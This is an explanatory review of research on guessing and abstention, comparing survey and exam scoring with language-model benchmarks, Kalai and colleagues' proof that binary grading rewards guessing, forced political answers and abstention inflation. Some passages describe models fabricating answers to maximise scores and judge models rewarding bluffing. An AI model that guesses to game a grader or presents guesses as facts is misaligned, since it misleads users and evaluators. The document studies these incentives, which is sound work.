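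Surveys can miss knowledge when people don't try hard to answer, as well as when they are cautious. Prior and Lupia (2008) randomly split more than 1,200 people into four groups and asked them 14 political questions. They gave two of the groups only a minute per question, and offered one of these two a dollar for each right answer. The group offered money averaged 11% more right answers than the other, with no extra time to look anything up. Some people evidently didn't try very hard without the dollar, as the theory of satisficing would predict.

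Strict grading can make people seem to know less than they do. Gibson and Caldeira (2009) asked Americans what office William Rehnquist had held. 12% said Chief Justice, and another 30% said he was a Supreme Court justice, which the national election survey's scoring would have marked as wrong. When a different group chose the Chief Justice from three names, 71% picked Rehnquist. Correcting for guessing lowers that to 56%, still far above 12%, though seeing the name may have helped people remember.

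### Wrong answers that people say they are sure of

Matthew Graham's *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) used 161 questions from 11 surveys to compare the share of people who said "don't know" with the average confidence of those who answered. When more people said "don't know" to a question, those who answered it tended to be less sure. The share of "don't know" responses explained about half of the variation in average confidence. A survey that leaves the option out lacks this sign of low confidence, unless it also asks people how sure they are.

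Researchers often treat a wrong answer as a misperception, meaning a firmly held false belief, and some count only people who say they are certain. Graham (2022) tested this in *Measuring Misperceptions?* by asking the same people the same questions twice. In one survey, 1,749 people had to say which of four areas the US government spends least on, with no "don't know" option. Only 28.4% correctly chose foreign aid, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. People who were wrong were nearly as certain as people who were right, averaging 2.83 and 2.92 respectively on a five-point scale. One to three weeks later, 65% of those who had been right gave the same answer, compared with 49% of those who had been wrong. People who were very sure of a wrong answer were no more likely to repeat it than people who weren't sure at all.

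Still, 49% is well above the 25% that random picks would produce. Many of these people had some reason to prefer their wrong answer, whereas the correction for guessing assumes that people who don't know the answer pick at random. The formula would estimate that only about 5% of them knew the answer, but if a tempting wrong option attracts people, the number of wrong answers can't be used to estimate how many others guessed right by luck.

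Graham distinguishes a blind guess from a "miseducated" guess, in which someone reasons from real but misleading information. One Republican was 87% certain that President Obama had never released a birth certificate, reasoning that there would otherwise be no controversy. In the second survey, the same person was 75% certain that Obama had released it. Across several surveys, people who said they were 100% certain of a wrong answer later gave it an average probability of about 75%, compared with about 95% for people who were certain of a right answer. According to Graham, a "don't know" option removes many blind guesses, but the people who still answer don't necessarily hold firm beliefs.

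These results suggest that polls overstate how many people firmly believe false things. Guay's dissertation *Misinformed?* estimates that apparent misperceptions in surveys are four times more likely to be uncertain guesses than firm beliefs. But Graham concludes in *Trump's Big Lie* that most Republicans who endorse Donald Trump's false claims about the 2020 election really believe them.

Guesses can also exaggerate political differences. Shen and colleagues report that fewer than 9% of the 180 media polls in an earlier analysis offered "don't know" or "not sure". In their experiment, people were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their party. The gap was 21 points among people who were offered a "don't know" option and told not to guess. Because the researchers changed both at once, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the option.

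People also give many wrong answers when "don't know" is available. In *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing*, Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá (2020) analysed 84,469 interviews from 34 countries, in which people answered "true", "false" or "don't know" to up to 13 scientific statements. Wrong answers were most common among people with middling scores, which the researchers interpret as confidence growing faster than knowledge. Willingness to guess could produce a similar pattern. Among people who know nothing, those who always guess will get about half the answers right and appear to have middling knowledge, while those who always say "don't know" will score zero.

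### Exams that take marks off for errors

Exams have long used penalties to discourage such guessing, and some researchers now propose them for tests of language models. Until 2016, the SAT, an American university entrance exam, gave one point for a right answer to a five-option multiple-choice question, gave nothing for a blank and deducted a quarter of a point for an error. Math with Bad Drawings' *The Lesson I Learned from Hating on the SAT's Guessing Policy* (2014) shows that, on average, one of five blind guesses earns a point and the other four lose a quarter each, for a total of zero, the same as leaving all five questions blank.

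For questions with k options, Chance's *Musing About Changes in the SAT* gives the general rule, known as formula scoring. The score is the number of right answers minus 1/(k − 1) times the number of wrong ones. For someone who answers every question, this is the correction for guessing in another form, since

p − (1 − p)/(k − 1) = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

A student with a probability q of being right on an SAT question could expect q − (1 − q)/4 points from answering it. That is positive when q is above 20%, so 20% was the confidence threshold, above which answering scores better on average than abstaining. A student who could rule out just one of the five options had a 25% chance of guessing right, so students who left such questions blank because they weren't sure gave up about 0.06 points per question on average.

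In Baldiga's *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2012), participants were given 20 history questions from SAT practice tests and could skip as many as they liked. Only some participants lost a quarter point for each wrong answer. All of them later had to answer all 20 questions and estimate how likely each answer was to be right, with money at stake. Nobody skipped a question when there was no penalty. With the penalty, men skipped 1.57 questions on average and women 2.84.

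The forced answers showed that men and women knew the same amount and were equally confident, so neither knowledge nor confidence explains the difference in how often they skipped questions. Baldiga also measured participants' attitudes to risk by offering them gambles with odds like those of answering a question. In the published version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, these attitudes explain less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly lower.

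Skipping a question lowers the expected score only slightly. Someone with a 40% chance of answering correctly loses a quarter of a point on average by skipping. At that rate, the difference between 2.84 and 1.57 skipped questions comes to about a third of a point out of 20. The loss can still add up over a long exam or matter to someone near a cut-off. Tannenbaum (2012), cited by Baldiga, attributes up to 40% of the gender gap in mathematics SAT scores from autumn 2001 to skipped questions. In *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, Coffman and Klinowski (2020) found that removing penalties from a university admissions exam narrowed the gender gaps in both skipped questions and scores.

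Other exams have produced different results. In *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, Perrone and Funk (2016) randomly varied which questions carried penalties in a final exam for more than 500 economics students in Spain. Women did better than men on questions with and without penalties, and their lead was larger on those with penalties. Risk-averse students answered differently but didn't get lower scores overall. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* found no disadvantage for women on tests that took marks off for errors but gave credit for partial knowledge. Penalties change who answers, but whether that changes how students rank depends on the exam and on how much the cautious students know.

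When the College Board (2014) announced that it was dropping the SAT's penalty for wrong answers, it called scoring by right answers alone "simpler, more transparent" and encouraged students to answer every question. It didn't give unfairness to cautious students as its reason. Education Week (2014) described the change as a way to take some of the strategy out of the test. Inside Higher Ed wrote that under the old rules, students played "strategy games" about how many options they had to eliminate before a guess was worthwhile.

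Without a penalty for wrong answers, a blind guess on a five-option question earns 0.2 points on average. Someone who leaves ten such questions blank scores about two points less than someone who knows just as little but guesses. Under the old penalty, they would have scored about the same. Dropping the penalty therefore removes the effect of temperament only if everyone answers every question. Everyone did in Baldiga's experiment, but in an earlier study of high school students in Jerusalem, Ben-Shakhar and Sinai (1991) found that girls skipped more questions than boys even when wrong answers weren't penalized and the instructions told students to guess.

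## Why does giving no credit for "don't know" reward guessing?

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for an error or a blank, as the SAT has done since 2016. Kalai and colleagues think this rule helps explain why models still guess despite years of work to stop them. They first prove that "I don't know" is never the best reply under such a rule.

### The proof

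OpenAI's 2025 preprint on this argument gives the example of a question about the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it, but DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Suppose a grader gives one point for the right date and the model has no idea what it is. A random date earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the zero points for "I don't know."

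In the general version, a prompt has a finite set of plausible replies, some of which are abstentions. A binary grader gives 0 to every abstention, 1 to at least one other reply, and either 0 or 1 to the rest. The test-taker knows these rules but not which replies earn the point, so it can only assign probabilities to the answer keys the grader might be using. Kalai and colleagues' Observation 1 is that no abstention has the highest expected score, whatever those probabilities are.

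The proof starts from the fact that under every possible answer key, at least one substantive reply earns the point. The substantive replies' probabilities of being right must therefore add up to at least 1. (They can add up to more, because "1.5" and "3/2" may both be right.) If there are N such replies, at least one has a probability of 1/N or higher. Under a binary grader, a reply's expected score is its probability of being right, so this reply's expected score is above zero, while an abstention's is exactly zero.

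The proof applies to any model, however it works and however much it knows. A model that can search the web has fewer gaps in its knowledge but still scores better by guessing when a search finds nothing. The proof does assume that some substantive reply is right. In BBQ, a test of social bias, one question asks who probably planted a bomb when all that is known is that two people fled the scene. The answer key lists "unknown" as correct, so Observation 1 doesn't apply.

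### How a penalty changes the best policy

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention still scores zero. Someone with a probability q of being right can expect

q − (1 − q)L

points from answering. This is positive when q(1 + L) is greater than L, so answering beats abstaining when

q > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. The SAT's old penalty of a quarter of a point gives 0.25/1.25, or 20%, as before.

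Suppose a model takes a 100-question test and has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 20% chance on each of the other 40. If it answers everything, it can expect 57 right answers from the first group and 8 from the second. If it abstains on the second group, it can expect 57 right answers and 3 errors. The table shows the expected score for each strategy under the four penalties that Kalai and colleagues use.

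| Penalty L | Confidence threshold | Score for answering everything (65 right, 35 wrong) | Score for abstaining when doubtful (57 right, 3 wrong, 40 abstentions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 65 | 57 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | −40 | 48 |
| 9 | 90% | −250 | 30 |

The model knows the same amount in both columns. With no penalty, guessing earns it eight extra points, and nothing in the score reflects the 32 extra errors. Guessing on the doubtful questions changes the score by 8 − 32L, so any penalty above a quarter of a point makes abstaining the better policy. (The preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

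A grader can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0, answering again has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75%. On this scale, the model in the example would score 87 if it abstained when doubtful and 65 if it answered everything.

OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini show this effect on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher, but it made 56 more errors per 100 questions. If each correct answer earned one point, even a penalty of 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

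GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower because it abstained more often, not because it was less able to answer the questions. When Kalai and colleagues added a note that only correct answers would earn credit, it abstained on just 1.5% of questions and answered 21.8% correctly, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2% with the same note. Adding the note raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 5.8 percentage points and its error rate by about 56 points.

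### Chow's reject rule

The threshold is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an "optimum rejection rule" for a machine that could label a pattern or reject it, for instance by passing it to a person.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version of Chow's rule in which an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c, and a right answer has no loss. The machine should give its most likely label only if that label's probability is above 1 − c. The same rule applies to exam scores. A right answer earns 1 + L points more than an error and 1 point more than a blank, so if the loss for an error is scaled to 1, the loss for a blank is 1/(1 + L). Substituting this for c gives a threshold of 1 − 1/(1 + L), or L/(1 + L). Under binary grading, L is zero and c is 1, so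 a rejection has the same loss as an error and the machine would never reject anything.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only for a machine that knows the exact probabilities, which is impossible in practice. But the machine only needs to know whether the probability is above the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, it should answer whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. A model that is right 60% of the time when it computes 90% would still answer too often. Under binary grading, such mistakes don't lower its expected score, because answering is the best policy at any probability above zero.

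### Which benchmarks give credit for "don't know"?

Observation 1 matters only if developers use tests with binary grading. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR are multiple-choice tests scored by accuracy. BIG-Bench Hard mixes multiple choice with answers that must match a key exactly. Omni-MATH and MATH, a set of competition problems, compare the final answer with a known solution. IFEval checks whether a reply followed instructions, such as avoiding commas. SWE-bench runs tests on a model's fix for a software bug, and a broken fix gets the same score as "I couldn't find a fix".

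The ninth is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Its main score is accuracy, but it also reports a calibration error, which was above 70% for most models at the time.

The exception is WildBench, in which a judge model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its rubric, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues infer from the rubric, without measuring it, that "I don't know" may score below a reply with false statements. A judge model might give a higher score to an abstention that explains what is missing. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that judge models sometimes reward bluffing by marking long, wrong answers to mathematical problems as correct.

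Most of these benchmarks are no longer prominent. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) still says that four even older tests dominate leaderboards, but those tests are now too easy for the best models. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* explains that when every leading model scores in the 90s, a test no longer helps anyone choose between them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into a widely used index, still included GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam in April 2026. By late November, only Humanity's Last Exam remained of the two, in the form of HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of its questions.

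Seven of the nine tests now in the index consist of long tasks or research-level problems rather than short factual questions. Developers advertise results on similar tests. According to Vellum, a software company, the table Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 began with Terminal-Bench-Science, in which a model carries out scientific work on a computer.

The scoring has changed less than the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes some tests that a model passes only if its program meets every check, and others that give zero if the work fails any essential requirement. In AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated office projects, a model can abandon a task and give a reason, but the instructions reserve this for impossible tasks and warn against using it "to escape difficulty". HLE-Diamond asks for a confidence score with each answer but marks only the answer.

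AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 factual questions, is the only test in the index that treats "I don't know" as better than an error. Its net score adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and leaves abstentions at zero. Instead of this net score, the index uses accuracy, which gives abstentions no credit and makes up 10% of the index, and a measure of how well the model avoids false answers, which makes up 5%.

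Some newer tests discourage a narrower kind of risk-taking. In AutomationBench-AA, which makes up another 5% of the index, an agent earns partial credit for each objective it completes but scores zero if it breaks a rule. Suppose it has completed 60% of a task, and its next step will either finish the task or break a rule. Stopping earns 0.6, so it should continue only if its chance of success is above 60%. An agent that does nothing still scores zero.

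### What the proof leaves open

Observation 1 identifies the best policy for a test-taker who cares only about the score. It doesn't show that training produces a model that follows this policy, and GPT-5-mini doesn't follow it. Abstaining on SimpleQA lowered its accuracy by almost six points.

Some models also fail to follow the best policy when the prompt spells it out. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, gave it the probability that the answer was right, and stated the threshold for answering. The model then had to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, it should answer if the threshold is 50% and abstain if the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold,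 the models averaged 0.037.

These models didn't have to estimate their own accuracy, yet they made almost no use of the number. In a separate test on ordinary questions, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one point, while adding a line that offered "I abstain" as a reply changed it a lot. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more at higher thresholds, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored better by never answering.

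A model could learn to guess without doing any such arithmetic, because in reinforcement learning with binary rewards a lucky guess earns a reward and an abstention never does. But this only works if the model guesses correctly at some point during training. If it guesses at a question eight times and has a 20% chance of being right each time, there is an 83% chance that at least one guess earns the reward. If it guesses a birthday at random eight times, the chance is about 2%. In the other 98% of cases, all the guesses earn zero, just as abstentions would, so training on this question favors neither. Binary rewards should therefore encourage educated guesses much more than blind ones. Blind guessing may instead be left over from pretraining, after which models already produce well-formed dates for unknown birthdays.

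Benchmarks can also affect models that never train on them, because developers use the scores to decide what to build and release. Ravikumar distinguishes this selection from the direct effect of rewards in training, and both from the decisions of companies that deploy a model in medicine or law. Changing how a leaderboard scores abstention would affect selection, but it would affect training only where developers also train on the benchmark's questions, as they have with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

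Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers didn't agree. For GPT-5, this cut errors from about 44% of questions to 14%, but accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the change, even though all four models would have scored higher with it if each error had lost them one point.

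This is evidence of an incentive, but Kalai and colleagues don't name a developer who dropped a fix because of it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA because it abstained more, which suggests that the company considers more than such scores. Developers can also select only from the models that training has produced.

### Rewarding a guess is different from rewarding certainty

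Suppose a question asks for a year, and a model has a 40% chance of being right if it answers 1931. It could reply "probably 1931" or "certainly 1931". A grader that checks only the year gives both replies the same mark, so each has an expected score of 0.4. Binary grading therefore gives the model a reason to name a year but no reason to sound sure of it. An error penalty wouldn't give it a reason to sound sure either, because both replies would lose the same number of points if the year was wrong.

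Discussions of the argument often fail to distinguish fabrication from overconfidence. For example, a figure caption in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents binary grading as a cause of both. Fabrication follows from Observation 1, but a confident tone needs a further cause. It could come from pretraining text, which is full of unhedged statements, or from raters who prefer confident answers and reward models that score them higher.

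Binary grading rewards precision, however, and readers can mistake precision for confidence. The preprint compares "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. If the answer key requires an exact date, the vague answer scores zero even if it is true. If a model learns to name a day, its answers will suggest more knowledge than it has, even if its tone never changes.

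Tone can affect the score when the grader reads the whole reply, but sounding sure doesn't raise a model's score on SimpleQA or HLE-Diamond. The instructions for SimpleQA's judge model allow hedges, so a reply such as "I could be mistaken, but I think it was 1931" counts as correct if 1931 is right and as incorrect if it isn't. HLE-Diamond gives full marks to a right answer even when the model states a confidence of 5%.

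Cruder graders can penalise hedged answers by accident. One of Moon's graders was a program that counted a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contained a phrase from a list. It gave no credit for a correct year if the reply opened with such a phrase. Moon hand-checked 60 replies on which this program and a judge model disagreed, and agreed with the judge model on 87% and with the program on 10%. For one model, OLMo 3, the choice between these two ways of spotting abstentions accounted for most of a 0.31-point gap between two versions of its score.

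Other grading programs make the opposite error and can reward a model for evading the question. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) examined the published graders of eight benchmarks that combine text and images. When a reply contained no recognisable answer, six of the eight graders assigned one anyway. Four published scoring rules gave contradictory results for the same rambling reply, and one kind of rule rewarded replies that never committed to an answer.

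If a grader sometimes mistakes hedged answers for abstentions, the penalty for wrong answers determines whether hedging raises a model's expected score. Suppose the grader misreads one hedged answer in ten, and the model has a 60% chance of being right. Under binary grading, a flat answer scores 0.60 points on average and a hedged one 0.54, so sounding sure is slightly better. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the flat answer averages −0.60 and the hedged one −0.54. Hedging is then slightly better, because the grader's mistake sometimes cancels the penalty.

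## What happens when a prompt demands an answer, or offers "don't know"?

Stating a scoring rule in the prompt can change a model's behaviour without further training. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining on SimpleQA when Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess.

For every 100 questions, the note added 5.8 right answers and 55.9 wrong ones, so roughly one in eleven of the added answers was right. These are net figures, because the totals come from separate runs and some answers may have changed between them. For example, if two right answers in the first run became wrong in the second, the model must have correctly answered 7.8 of the questions it had first abstained on, instead of 5.8.

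Even so, GPT-5-mini tended to abstain on questions it was less likely to get right. When it was free to abstain, 43% of the answers it gave were right, compared with about 9% of those it added when pressed to answer. Nine per cent is better than picking a random name or date would achieve, so the model had some useful information about these questions. But a penalty of just over 0.1 points per wrong answer would cancel the gain from guessing.

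The note made little difference to o4-mini, which already answered almost every question. Without a demand in the prompt, o4-mini behaved much as GPT-5-mini did with one. Since both models got the same plain questions, the difference between them must come from how OpenAI built and trained them.

Larger models differ in the same way. The scores Kalai and colleagues report imply that, when asked plainly, Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1% of the questions, Grok 4 on 4%, GPT-5 on 7% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 33%. The note changed the accuracy of the first three by at most one percentage point, but raised Claude's from 37% to 46%. If Claude then answered every question, about 27% of its added answers were right, so its forced guesses were more often right than GPT-5-mini's.

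SimpleQA's grader accepts hedged answers, so this experiment measures how often GPT-5-mini guessed but not whether it presented its guesses as facts. The note also combined a scoring rule with an instruction to guess, so either could have caused the change.

### Making models take sides

Opinion questions have no answer key, so researchers have to judge forced answers by whether they stay the same. The Political Compass Test, a popular source of such questions, is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". People can agree or disagree, strongly or not, but the test has no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

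Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the propositions and the four options without insisting on a choice. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one for 75.8% of the propositions. In a sample of 100 replies without a valid choice, models stressed that they couldn't express an opinion in 95, gave arguments for both sides in 63, and refused to answer in only six. Most of these replies therefore had some content that the test couldn't record.

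The researchers then tried four ways of demanding an answer. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the most extreme added that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. Both versions of GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to at least 80.6% of the propositions under these prompts, while both versions of GPT-4 gave almost none. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned terrible consequences. A study that reports only valid answers can therefore include or exclude a model depending on how forcefully the prompt demands an answer.

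Models' forced answers also changed with the wording of the prompt. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten near-identical versions of the opening question and tried them on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, the two most compliant models. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Mistral contradicted itself in this way on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23.

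One stray answer in ten is enough to count as a contradiction, so these figures can overstate how erratic the models were. If stray answers were spread evenly, a rate of 4.5% would produce 23 contradictions. But changing a word or two could also shift a model's overall result further on the test's political map than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

Both models stayed in the map's left-libertarian quarter with all ten wordings, so their answers were not random in the way Converse described for people without opinions. The result seems to fit Zaller and Feldman's theory better, in which people have reasons for both sides and the question influences which ones come to mind. Most of the unforced replies gave arguments for both sides.

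The answers changed again when Röttger and colleagues asked for a blog post or opinion piece that took a clear stance. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in its essays, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition. This one-sided pattern suggests that part of the change comes from a tendency tied to the format, such as agreeing with a statement when "agree" is a listed option.

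### Do newer models still depend on the format?

The models in that study are long out of date, but the problem remains. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) notes that researchers still use the test despite the criticism. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes a model that wrote balanced text for all 84 political prompts, and argues that the left-wing lean in earlier studies may come from formats that don't allow balanced answers. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), Wachter, Radloff and colleagues let GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model reply freely to 105 political statements, and classified replies that avoided the issue separately. The standard versions of both models tended to avoid taking sides.

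Models differ in which prompts lead them to avoid answering. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku often gave no opinion when the prompt supplied no motive for forming one. The older Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only when the prompt encouraged it to reason as a party supporter. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) excludes four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, from its American election survey results because they refused too often, gave unstable answers or were affected by the order of the options.

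Forced answers can still contain information. The same paper compares models before and after instruction tuning. Qwen 2.5 7B gave conservative answers to 46% of the questions before tuning, close to the 50% expected from coin flips, and to 20% afterwards. Post-training had evidently made the model lean away from conservative answers, though the test can't show whether it would also do so in ordinary conversation.

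A left lean on one set of political questions may not appear on another. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, and their votes were closest to the recommendations of centrist parties, although answers to a standard questionnaire had suggested that models lean left. Both tasks ask the model to take a position, so the lack of a neutral option can't be the whole reason for the difference. Some models also changed their votes when the language of the question changed. GPT-5.4 was 98% consistent across four languages, while a Mistral model was 50% consistent.

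### Does a neutral option change the results?

Adding a neutral option to a test often barely changes the balance among the other answers. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "Prefer not to answer" to bias-test questions about social groups. Models used the option, but their preferences among the other answers rarely shifted by more than five percentage points. In *QSTN* (2025), removing the refusal option from survey questions changed models' answers less than reversing the order of the options or rephrasing the question did.

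Elkjær and Wlezien found the same with people. In both cases, a stable balance can hide many weak answers.

A better test is whether the remaining answers predict the model's other choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by choosing between pairs. They compared each ranking with one based on the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract value pairs, they chose one of those answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

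Leaving out those neutral answers made the rankings from abstract pairs better predictors of the rankings from dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. The forced choices evidently included many weak preferences that obscured the stronger ones. But when Mahajan and colleagues offered the neutral options in the dilemmas as well, the correlations for many models fell to around zero or below. Some models chose "Depends" or "Equal Preference" so often that too few decisions remained to rank the values.

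A restricted format can be the better choice when the aim is to predict how people answered a survey. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, had ten models simulate German and American respondents using eight methods, producing 32 million answers. Methods that restricted the model to the survey's own options matched the human data best overall. This is consistent with the evidence from the Political Compass Test, because the people being simulated had also picked from a fixed list. The task was to predict their choices, not to find out whether the model had an opinion.

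Offering "don't know" doesn't seem to affect models the way it affects people. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) gave models survey questions with and without a "Don't know" option, as Schuman and Presser had done with people. The experiments, which also tested other survey effects, covered nine models and 2,578 pairs of questions. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the models generally didn't reproduce the human patterns.

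### Invented elections and miners' strikes

Models also give answers about things that don't exist, as people did about the Public Affairs Act. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names and terms into 62,411 invented ones, including the "Dock Hill miners' strike" and the "Polish Amarante municipal election". They kept only names that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A judge model then checked whether each reply was an abstention or gave information about the invented thing.

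Six widely used open models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time on average when a question asked whether the thing existed. They supplied an answer 33.4% of the time when it asked what the name meant. Neither question demanded an answer, but the second implied that there was something to explain. The first resembles a no-opinion filter in a survey, which reminds people that they may have nothing to say. However, the experiment didn't add a "don't know" option, and it asked for facts rather than opinions.

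The models behind these averages differed widely. Gemma 3 12B invented information in 73.3% of its replies and Llama 3.1 8B in 7.3%. Some of Llama's advantage may be general caution, because models that abstained more on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones. Some of the invented names also allow an educated guess. A reader can infer from "Dock Hill miners' strike" that miners stopped work at Dock Hill, much as some Americans guessed at the purpose of the Monetary Control Act.

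### Choosing "Unknown" on questions a model can answer

Giving a model the option to abstain can also make it withhold right answers. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* calls this "abstention inflation". Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, all smaller, cheaper members of their model families, on 1,000 logic problems. Each problem gave some facts and a conclusion, and the model had to say whether the conclusion was true or false. Half the problems came from FLD, a computer-generated set with proofs of up to 20 steps, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language.

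With only "True" and "False" to choose from, the models got 79% right on average. Adding "Unknown" as an option lowered their accuracy by 19.8 percentage points. The models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of the problems, although every problem had a definite answer.

Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with other words. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" produced about the same amount of abstention. So did "Triangular" and "Cerulean", which never changed the abstention rate by more than 6.2 points. In one reply, the model wrote that it would use "'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option says. But a third choice beside "True" and "False" has few plausible uses other than expressing uncertainty, and that reply suggests the model inferred this, as a model with real doubts might.

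The more direct evidence comes from repeating the abstained problems without the extra option. The models then got about 66% right, whereas coin flips would get 50%. The correction for guessing gives

(0.66 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.32,

so about a third of the abstentions would be on problems the model could solve, and the rest on problems where it would have to guess. Ling and colleagues make the same calculation and treat 32% as a minimum. It isn't quite that, because a model with a 66% chance on every one of these problems would get the same score without being sure of any.

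In the most extreme result, GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" on 69.4% of the FLD problems, although it had got 61.9% of them right without that option. Corrected for guessing, a score of 61.9% on a true-or-false test corresponds to knowing only 24% of the answers and guessing the other 76%. When the model had to answer the problems it had abstained on, it got 52.5% right, indistinguishable from chance. Most of these abstentions therefore look like justified doubt, although Ling and colleagues call this result the clearest case against the idea that abstention reflects real uncertainty.

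In other cases, the models abstained on problems they could often solve. Without the option to abstain, the success rate on these problems reached 83.4% for one combination of model and dataset, or 67% after the correction. When Ling and colleagues asked the models whether each abstention was due to their own limits or because the problem had no answer, between 94.6% and 100% of the replies were that the problem had no answer.

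That explanation was wrong, but it may show how the models read the option. In both datasets, "Unknown" is the right answer to some problems because the given facts don't settle them. A model that picks it may therefore be making a mistaken claim about the logic instead of admitting doubt. The extra option also makes the task harder. With two options, a model that fails to find a proof can choose "False" and have a decent chance of being right, but with three it needs a reason to prefer "False" to "Unknown". Reading the option as a claim about the logic doesn't easily explain why "I don't know" had the same effect, since those words describe the model's own knowledge.

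The models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of the problems that had no answer, compared with 34.5% of the others. When they answered "True" or "False" with "Unknown" available, they were right about 91% of the time, compared with 66% on the problems where they abstained. They also abstained more on longer proofs.

### Why the same model abstains on one test and not another

Ling and colleagues examined instruction tuning as a possible cause. Among the small Olmo-3-7B models, adding the option raised the computed probability of "Unknown" most in the instruction-tuned version, and very little in a version that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They suggest that tuning examples teach models to abstain without distinguishing problems that have no answer from problems that are merely hard. In the Gemma 4 family, tuning made the two smaller models abstain more but had little such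 effect on the two larger ones. Stronger models might therefore show much less abstention inflation.

Ling and colleagues also claim that a model's written reasoning often supports the right answer even when its final answer is "Unknown". The evidence for this is weak. A separate program judged that the reasoning supported the right answer in 40.6% of the cases where the model abstained and the wrong answer in 37.4%, which they acknowledge is close to an even split.

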